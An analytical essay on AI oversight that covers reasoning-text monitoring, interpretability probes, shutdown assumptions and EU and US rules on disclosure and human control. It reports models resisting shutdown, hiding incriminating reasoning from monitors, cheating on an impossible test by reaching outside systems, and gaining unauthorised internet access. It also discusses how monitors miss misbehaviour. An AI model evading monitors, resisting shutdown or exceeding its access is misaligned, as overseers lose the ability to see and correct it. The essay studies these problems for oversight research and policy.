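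Guan and colleagues defend including tests without misbehaviour by arguing that, as models become better behaved, they produce too few bad actions for researchers to measure how many a monitor catches. In current models, results on these tests also correlated to some extent with results on tests of misbehaviour. But OpenAI says that how well they predict real failures is an open question. The results are good evidence that reasoning text helps monitors, but much weaker evidence about how much deliberate sabotage monitors would miss.

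### Why the evidence may not last

Monitorability can change from one model release to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which asked developers to report such changes. That paper recommended monitoring reasoning text but warned that this would miss some misbehaviour and might be fragile.

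In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write, as indirect measures of monitorability. Models that predict text better before further training can do more without written reasoning, and later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls both measures imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

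Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. The training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. Nobody yet knows whether it would work as well on a model such as Astra.

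Greater visibility could even make monitoring worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend that developers publish raw reasoning text. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) argues that publication could pressure developers to make the text presentable, and a model trained to write presentable reasoning might stop revealing its bad intentions. Developers could avoid this by giving regulators confidential access, but the public would then have to trust the regulators' reports.

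### From reading a model's internals to assuring its safety

If models write down less of their reasoning, one response is to look inside them. An argument for interpretability as a guarantee of safety could go like this:

1. Researchers can record a model's internal activity.
2. They can recognise the patterns that represent something dangerous, such as an intention to deceive.
3. Those patterns control what the model does.
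4. If researchers find no dangerous pattern, the model doesn't have one.
5. So researchers can assure people that the model is safe.

There is a good case for examining a model's internals, because anything that affects its answer must pass through its internal computation, even if the model leaves it out of its reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum thinks interpretability could eventually replace or even surpass monitoring of reasoning text. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view, writes that when researchers deliberately give a model a hidden goal that it is aware of, they can usually find the goal, for example by examining the model's internals.

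At each layer, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model itself can easily record these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict whether the activations contain a certain kind of information.

Li and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-14B's activations to recognise three steps in its security reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. The researchers had recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning, so the probes might have detected the text it was reading rather than the reasoning that led to its answer.

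To find out whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. Li and colleagues replaced the part of the activations their vulnerability probe relied on with an average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, whereas the same operation on five random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. That is some evidence of a causal role, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

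They also looked for a small part of the model that controlled its deference to the Stanford professor. They used activation patching, which copies activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. If the copied part carries the professor's influence, the model should move back towards the right answer. They measured this as follows:

Restoration = (patched margin − hinted margin) ÷ (clean margin − hinted margin)

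The margin is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the hinted one. Suppose it is 4 without the hint, −2 with the hint and 1 after patching. The restoration is then (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the hint's effect. To count as evidence, a patch also had to restore more of the margin in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in similar cases where it hadn't.

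None of the seven tests established this. An initial scan looked promising, but the signal disappeared when the researchers patched the selected parts and tested new cases. They suggest that the influence may be spread across the model, or that their methods may be too limited to find it. The monitor easily detected the same behaviour from outside, so a developer can know that a model does something without knowing which part is responsible.

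The claim that a clean result means a safe model is the hardest to defend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden goal, and a scan detects 80 per cent of these goals but raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other models. It passes 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the scan.

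That reduction is useful, but researchers usually measure the detection rate on goals they planted themselves. If the scan finds only 30 per cent of goals that arise naturally, it passes 70 dangerous models, and the chance is about 7.6 per cent. Taylor likewise warns that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with future systems, which may understand their situation better and do work that is harder for people to check.

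Defenders of interpretability can reply that it doesn't have to provide a guarantee. An imperfect probe is still worthwhile if it catches something other methods miss, and OpenAI describes interpretability and monitoring reasoning text as complementary. This is a sensible case for monitoring, but defenders who make it give up the original conclusion that researchers can assure a model's safety.

Developers were using interpretability in roughly this limited way in late 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, before people respond. The Frontier Model Forum had judged in January that interpretability could not yet provide as much insight as reasoning text.

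The need for it is growing faster than that judgement might suggest. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring reasoning text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, expresses doubt that OpenAI's investment in other methods will produce an adequate replacement.

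### From noticing danger to switching it off

People sometimes dismiss worries about AI by saying that somebody would notice a dangerous system and switch it off. This takes only a few words to say, but it relies on at least six premises:

1. The system shows signs of danger before it does serious harm.
2. Somebody sees these signs and understands them.
3. Enough time remains to act.
4. That person has the authority and willingness to stop the system, or can reach somebody who does.
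5. The system stops.
6. Stopping it ends the danger.

If each premise held in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Assuming independence is also generous, because a system that understood how its overseers worked might be better at hiding signs of danger, acting quickly and evading attempts to stop it, so several premises could fail together.

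An incident at UK AISI gives the argument some support. The institute was testing a model's hacking abilities with a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The alert came from ordinary computer security, so noticing the problem did not depend on reading the model's reasoning.

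The same incident suggests that stopping a system does not always end the danger. If a model has started a program on somebody else's computer, that program may keep running after the model is switched off. Switching off an open-weight model also does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, but the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices.

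Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of them. A newer model receives only 40 flags. It may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with a detection rate of 40 per cent. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects security restrictions better, so fewer flags may well reflect better behaviour in its case. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, still argues that some of the apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

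Detection also has to come early enough to stop the harm. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards in *Loss of Oversight*. An investigation may establish exactly what went wrong and help prevent a repetition, but it can't stop the original harm. Delay is even more dangerous with a system that acts faster than the housing agent or does more damage per action.

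The premise about authority is partly about incentives. If the housing agent shows an ambiguous sign of trouble, the officer has to weigh the risk against the thousands of late payments that stopping it would cause. A company may have to weigh the risk against lost revenue and angry customers. People are therefore likely to be most reluctant to stop the systems they depend on most. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) treats knowing what a system is doing and being able to intervene as separate needs. Spending money on the first does not by itself overcome this reluctance.

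Models in recent shutdown experiments usually complied, but not always. Defenders can answer that an officer doesn't need the agent's cooperation, since she can cut off its access to the payment system. This reply is strong if the city controls every computer and account the agent uses, but weaker if the agent can get access elsewhere.

Defenders also argue more broadly that AI systems are likely to become dangerous gradually. Early failures would be small, and people would learn from them how to detect and stop larger ones. Taylor's assessment that people can usually catch AI systems when they deliberately do bad things gives this argument some support. But learning from small failures only works if later failures look similar and people can still detect them, and AISI's tests suggest that detection is becoming harder.

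The argument therefore works fairly well for a housing agent whose mistakes take effect slowly, show up in the records and can mostly be reversed, if the city has given someone the power to act. It gives little reassurance about a system that can do irreversible harm within minutes and has information about how people monitor it.

### Is an honest model also corrigible?

Honesty concerns what a model communicates, while corrigibility also concerns what it does when people try to correct it. Honesty can still look like an easy way to get control, because overseers could ask a model that always told the truth what it was doing and whether it would let them stop it.

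Suppose the officer asks the housing agent whether it will stop if she presses the button. It replies, "No, I will finish today's payments first", and then does so. The agent has been completely honest but has still resisted shutdown. Kimi was similarly open about hurrying to finish its repair in the shutdown experiments.

An agent can also influence the officer with true statements. It might tell her that 400 families will receive their rent money late if she stops the agent. A strict definition of honesty would count this as deception if the agent leaves out that half of the payments are wrong. But even if the agent mentions everything relevant, it may be choosing its words to make her less likely to press the button.

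In the other direction, corrigibility requires some honesty, but only towards certain people. The conditions that Soares and colleagues set forbid an agent to deceive its programmers, but not to deceive claimants. An agent could accept every correction from the city and still, on the city's instructions, falsely tell claimants that a caseworker had read their files.

The best argument for honesty is that an honest agent would reveal its lack of corrigibility in time for people to do something about it. If the agent admits during testing that it would ignore the button, the provider can retrain it and the city can refuse to use it. Taylor lists admissions by AI systems among the ways people currently catch deliberate misbehaviour.

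A model's honest statement that it will stop when asked is reliable only if the model knows what it would do. An agent might sincerely say that it will stop, then continue because it mistakes a genuine request for a forgery. Similarly, a model that doesn't mention a hint in a hint test may be concealing the hint's influence or may have no accurate information about it.

Current models also reveal less in their answers than in their reasoning. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". Monitors improved more when they saw the models' reasoning after these questions than when they saw only the answers. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming with users. The officer should therefore press the button during a test and check that the payments stop, as well as ask the agent whether it will stop.

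## How laws and policy proposals merge or exchange the goals

A law can require a test of whether the housing agent stops when told to, or it can accept something else, such as a manual that describes the stop button. Lawmakers sometimes merge several goals under one heading, so that evidence for one can pass as evidence for all. They may also exchange goals, by excusing an organisation from one duty if it fulfils another, or stagger them, so that one duty starts years before the rest.

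### Several goals under one heading

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III counts deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, which covers the housing agent. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and its fourth paragraph sets out what an overseer must be able to do.

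| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor its operation for anomalies | Explanation of the system in general, and monitoring |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | None directly, though it supports monitoring and override |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explanation, for the overseer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Override |
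| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Override |

Nothing in this list requires anyone to tell the claimant that the agent exists, and the explanations go to the overseer, not to her. The points are still separate requirements, so an agent with excellent interpretation tools but no way to halt it would fail point (e) even if it met point (c). But overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a simple tool doesn't need a stop button.

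Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do, but a provider can supply monitoring tools that nobody uses. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system while it is in use.

The goals merge more thoroughly in the summaries and guides that people use to apply the law. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page puts three of them in a single phrase, requiring that humans be able to "monitor, interpret, and override" the system. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes its non-binding guide to Article 14 as a guide on transparency. It sums up the article's fourth paragraph as "transparency, explainability and traceability", which omits the stop button.

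AESIA later sorts the points better, into understanding the system and having autonomy over it, and states that the powers in points (d) and (e) determine the level of human oversight. But one of its examples of an oversight measure is a system that shows families why it refused them aid and what would have changed the result. This explains the decision well to the families but gives the overseer no new power.

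European standards bodies are preparing a single standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Combining the three subjects does no harm if the standard sets separate tests for the records, the information and the stop function, but a single overall assessment could let good logs make up for a bad stop function.

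The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One principle, "transparency and explainability", covers making people aware that they are dealing with AI, helping them understand an output, and giving people who are harmed enough information to challenge it. The ability to override, repair or decommission a system comes under another principle, on robustness, security and safety. The OECD therefore separates override from disclosure and explanation, but combines those two. A government that required chatbot notices could report progress on transparency even if people whose claims were refused still received no reasons.

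Some legal scholars who studied the draft AI Act in 2022 argued that combinations like this have changed the meaning of transparency. It used to mean visibility, which let outsiders examine and check documents themselves. In AI policy it increasingly means explanation, where the organisation that holds the information decides what to tell people and how. The system itself can stay secret, and outsiders have no independent way to check whether the explanation is true.

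The scholars argued that journalists, researchers and regulators could examine a model's code and training data on other people's behalf. They were answering the common objection that ordinary people couldn't understand this material. Their main example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. People who tried to challenge the algorithm learned that officials had no access to its inputs.

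This criticism is strongest where an explanation could be unfaithful. Visibility also has limits, since publishing the lender's formula would not have revealed its unfairness to seasonal workers. The scholars also complained that the draft gave individuals no right to information about a system. The final Act partly addressed this with a right to explanation in Article 86.

### A human editor in place of a label

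Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption replaces disclosure to readers with an editor's power to change or reject the text.

The European Commission's guidelines (2026) set fairly strict conditions for this exception. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spell-checking, cursory approval and review by another AI system don't count. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

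Suppose the city uses AI to write a public guide to new housing-benefit rules. The city can publish the guide without a label if an official who knows the rules checks every statement and is free to reject the text. The guide needs a label if the official only corrects the grammar, or if an AI system rewrites the section on bonuses after the official has approved a careful draft.

For a tenant who relies on the guide, a real check of the facts is probably worth more than a label, especially since labels have done little to change how persuasive written messages are. Another argument for the exception is that if newspapers had to label every article in which AI played a part, readers might stop noticing the labels, even on articles that nobody had checked.

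Under this exchange, readers who want to know whether a person wrote a text still don't find out. They also can't tell a properly reviewed text from one whose publisher has broken the law, because neither carries a label. Companies that break the law do face substantial fines, of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The exception is also fairly narrow. It doesn't cover deepfakes, which need disclosure even if an editor has approved them, and the provider must still add machine-readable marks to AI-written text.

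Human involvement can also remove the requirement for a chatbot notice. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the requirement applies only if the system communicates with a person directly, not through a human intermediary. If a clerk reads out the agent's answer on the phone, the caller need not be told that it came from an AI system. The requirement also doesn't cover systems that work only in the background.

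### When human involvement removes the safeguards

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains a similar exchange with more serious consequences. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Austria's planned automated notices would need a law with suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to tell people about such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

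Human review after an automated decision is therefore a safeguard, but involving a person before the decision can take the safeguards away, because a decision that a person has really made is not solely automated. If a city adds a clerk to the process, these rules might no longer require it to tell the claimant about the agent or explain how the agent works.

Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" in Article 22 has long been a concern. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines to try to close the most obvious loophole. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and oversight must be more than a token gesture.

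The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made Article 22 of the GDPR even harder to avoid on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders, who formally made the decisions. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

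Without this ruling, a refused applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company. The lender made the decision but might not know how the score was produced, while the agency knew but could deny having made a decision. The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. It also concerned two separate organisations, so it is less certain to apply to a clerk who approves the output of the city's own agent.

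A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, dealt with what the person should learn. An Austrian mobile phone operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to show how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a counterfactual explanation. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must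 give it to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. This answers part of the complaint about secrecy, because someone outside the company can examine the information behind its explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends explanation to decisions that people make with the help of AI. Someone affected by such a decision can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

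*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for the Austrian social ministry, points out that the system need not have made the decision by itself, but its output must have mattered to the decision. How much it must have mattered is slightly unclear. The Act's article on this right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output, whereas recital 171, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, describes decisions based "mainly" on it. A housing office that treats the agent's output as one factor among several might try to rely on the recital's narrower wording.

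| How the city refuses a claim | GDPR rules on solely automated decisions | Article 86, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | Apply | Adds only what EU law doesn't already provide |
| A clerk approves nearly every refusal on sight | Probably apply | Fills any gap if they don't |
| A clerk assesses each claim and gives real weight to the agent's output | Don't apply | Gives a right to an explanation |

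Article 86 therefore corrects much of the GDPR's exchange of goals, but only for explanation. It doesn't give the claimant a right to have somebody reverse the decision, and she still depends on the city's appeals procedure for that.

Human participation also means different things under the two laws. Under the Austrian manual's interpretation, Article 14 requires general supervision of a system, not a detailed examination of each decision. An officer who watches error rates and can halt the agent might therefore satisfy Article 14 even if every refusal remained solely automated under the GDPR. A city that told claimants its agent was "under human oversight" would be correct, but many would probably think someone had read their papers.

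### Notices first, oversight later

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on the same day as the Article 50 notices until the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, separated the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The table lists the affected articles and their new dates, which come from Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reproduction of the official text.

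| Duty | Goal | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices, and labels for deepfakes and certain texts (Article 50) | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks (Article 50(2)) | Disclosure | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Monitoring | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Monitoring, explanation for overseers, and override | The same two dates |
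| Telling people that a high-risk system helps decide about them (Article 26(11)) | Disclosure | 2 December 2027 |

The news site Silicon Canals describes the law as starting with disclosure and reaching accountability later. That is broadly right, but the most useful notice for the housing-benefit claimant is also postponed. Article 26(11) would require the city to tell her that it used AI in deciding her claim. The law has started with notices for people who talk to chatbots or see AI-made content, while people affected by decisions that high-risk systems help make have to wait. In the meantime, the GDPR protects people subject to solely automated decisions.

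The Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards and other tools companies need to comply were not ready. This is fair, since providers can hardly build to a standard that doesn't exist. The same problem explains why disclosure tends to come first, even if nobody intends it to. A notice is easy to add, whereas a stop function that leaves a system in a safe state needs engineering, tests and agreement on what counts as safe.

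Amnesty International, quoted by Silicon Canals, criticised the delay for weakening the rules on the systems that pose the greatest risks. It also objected to the treatment of high-risk systems in service before the new rules begin, which have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Suppose both the city and a private lender introduce high-risk systems in March 2027 and don't significantly change their design. The city's system must meet the oversight requirements by August 2030, four years after the first notices. The lender has no deadline, and it has a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would make its model easier to oversee.

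### Does the right to explanation apply yet?

The Omnibus did not give Article 86 a new starting date. The article is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore seems to apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address.

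Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A city could argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so nobody can claim an explanation before then. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses, and that lawmakers would have included Article 86 in the list of exceptions if they had wanted to postpone it.

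The rule on older systems adds a second difficulty, because it limits when "this Regulation" applies to them, and that wording could cover Article 86 too. Every high-risk system in use today predates the new starting date, so on this reading the right would currently help no one. The European Commission reads the rule more narrowly in its Article 50 guidelines, writing that the exemption covers only the requirements and obligations for high-risk systems. On that view, the chatbot notices still apply to older systems, but this doesn't settle whether Article 86 counts as one of those obligations.

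The claimant's reading fits the dates better, while the city's is more consistent with the Act's definitions. Until a court or an authority decides, a refused claimant would be wise to rely on the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, and also cite Article 86. The claimant's position is much weaker if a clerk made the decision with the agent's help, because Article 86 was meant to fill that gap in the GDPR.

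### From a shutdown duty to a publication duty

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and all modified versions of it under the developer's control.

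The bill addressed some of the practical problems of stopping a system. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and their safety plans would have had to describe when they would order one. Large computing centres would also have needed to be able to cut off a customer's models. But the shutdown requirement wouldn't have covered copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

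Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

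The incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report include a model deceiving them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law thus requires developers to report a loss of control after it happens, but doesn't require them to have a working means of control beforehand.

The law does connect disclosure to override in one way, because the state can fine a developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a company writes that it will suspend a model under certain conditions, it has to do so, and the public can hold it to that promise. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can later change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

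New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and resemble SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

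The Illinois audits go beyond disclosure because an outsider checks what the developer has written about itself. But the auditor monitors the developer rather than the model, and an annual audit comes too late to interrupt a model during a harmful act.

### Proposals in Washington and London

Federal proposals in late 2026 put more weight on stopping dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

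| Law or proposal | Disclosure | Monitoring | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Published safety plan | Annual audits, incident reports | Developer must be able to shut its models down |
| SB 53, California | Published framework and model reports | Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Only what the developer promises in its framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published framework | Incident reports | None among its main duties |
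| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties to SB 53 | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | None among its main duties |
| FRONTIER Act, federal proposal | Not its main instrument | Evaluations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, federal proposal | Not its main instrument | Evaluations | Government must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act, federal discussion draft | Not its main instrument | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

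Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is named for monitoring, but its most distinctive part is a power to refuse approval for a model's release. Requiring approval before release is a strong form of control if the evaluators can recognise a dangerous model. The regulator still needs a separate way to halt an approved model that turns out to be dangerous in use, and blocking further sales would not stop the copies that customers already rely on.

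Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models without setting binding federal safety standards. A regulator would therefore have less legal guidance in deciding what is dangerous, and developers would find its decisions harder to predict. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining knowledge with power, because evaluators would work inside the companies and the government could act on their findings. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

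The table omits explanation because it is not a main aim of any of these laws or proposals. They deal mostly with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so someone in Chicago whose benefit claim was refused would have to look to other laws for a right to an explanation.

Britain's proposal is still too general to sort completely among the four goals. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

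Disclosure of risks and incidents means disclosure by developers or governments, and independent checks are a form of monitoring. Beneficial use is a purpose that AI could fail to serve even under perfect oversight. "Human oversight" is therefore the only heading that promises control. It includes the power to stop a system if it has the same meaning as in Article 14, but if it only requires a person somewhere in the process, a country could sign the compact without changing its systems. None of the four headings covers explanation for affected people.

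### The case for packages

Supporters of broad laws can reply that the goals belong together in practice. AESIA argues that monitoring a system requires understanding how it works, and that this requires transparency. The monitoring-only city is a counterexample to a strict reading of this argument, but understanding a system can still make its overseers more effective. A law that required only a stop button could also produce the override-only city.

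Packages also have administrative advantages. A provider can go through one assessment instead of four, and the same logs can help an officer investigate an incident, a regulator check compliance and a claimant's lawyer reconstruct a decision. Separate laws could set conflicting deadlines or define the same terms differently, and the AI Act and the GDPR already differ to some extent on human participation. Small companies in particular may find a single set of requirements easier to follow.

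None of this requires lawmakers to treat the goals as interchangeable. Article 14 combines several abilities but requires each one, so a provider can't make up for lacking one with more of another. Article 50(4) is harder to defend on these grounds because it accepts an editor's check in place of a label, and the two do different things for the reader. Its defenders have to argue that the check protects most of what the label was meant to protect. That is plausible when readers need a benefits guide to be accurate, but less so when they want to know who wrote an opinion piece.

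The political defence of a partial law is that it is better than none. SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, so California has incident reports and whistleblower protection that it would otherwise lack. Those reports could also supply evidence for a stronger law later. The risk is that a package loses its most demanding parts before it takes effect but keeps its name. SB 53's official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does describe what remained. In the EU, the duties that will apply last because of postponement are largely those that require somebody to build, staff and test something.

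## Which failures each goal catches and which it misses

Rules and arguments about oversight usually start with a safeguard, such as a notice or a stop button. Starting with the failures is also useful, because a safeguard that works well against one failure can be useless against another.

In the table below, a goal addresses a failure if meeting the goal would usually prevent, reveal or correct the failure. A goal helps if meeting it would do so only in favourable cases, or mainly by making another goal more effective. A goal leaves a failure untouched if meeting it would make little or no difference. Impersonation means an AI system passing for a person. The marks apply to cases where the deployer does its own monitoring and controls the override, as in the housing office.

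| Failure | Disclosure | Explanation | Monitoring | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Addressed | Untouched | Helped | Helped |
| A wrong decision about one person | Helped | Addressed | Helped | Addressed |
| A pattern of discrimination | Helped | Helped | Addressed | Helped |
| Slow drift | Untouched | Untouched | Addressed | Helped |
| A rare dangerous action | Untouched | Untouched | Helped | Helped |
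| Fast irreversible harm | Untouched | Untouched | Helped | Helped |
| A system that behaves well only when observed | Untouched | Untouched | Helped | Helped |
| An inattentive overseer | Untouched | Untouched | Helped | Untouched |
| A deployer who wants the harmful result | Helped | Helped | Untouched | Untouched |

A failure can continue even when a goal addresses it. For example, monitoring addresses slow drift by revealing it, but someone then has to repair or pause the system. No single goal addresses any of the last five failures, which include several of those that worry alignment researchers most.

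### Marks that are open to dispute

Explanation catches a wrong decision about one person only if she can recognise the error. The loan applicant recognised it because she knew how many payments she had missed. If the error lies in a rule that suits most people but not her, even a faithful explanation may leave her thinking the decision was correct. Monitoring can help, but a city that recalculates 200 of its 1,000 monthly refusals has an 80 per cent chance of never checking hers.

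A letter would expose discrimination by a lender that openly gave gender as a reason, but the 300 seasonal workers all received accurate letters that revealed none. Override is also of limited use against discrimination. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment often overrode the discriminatory model, but not specifically where it discriminated. The EDPS adds that a system for selecting people for arrest and search can do discriminatory harm before anyone intervenes, even if officers later release everyone it wrongly selected.

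Monitoring arguably deserves a better mark for rare dangerous actions, since companies do find them by searching their records. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard the search can be. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems because a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the automated search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, so a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August.

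Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of fewer than one per 100 million transcripts. However, people learned of the January incident seven months too late to stop it.

Fast irreversible harm leaves no time for a person to intervene, so the override has to be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This combines monitoring with override, and neither would be much use against fast harm without the other. It still fails whenever the classifier doesn't detect the danger.

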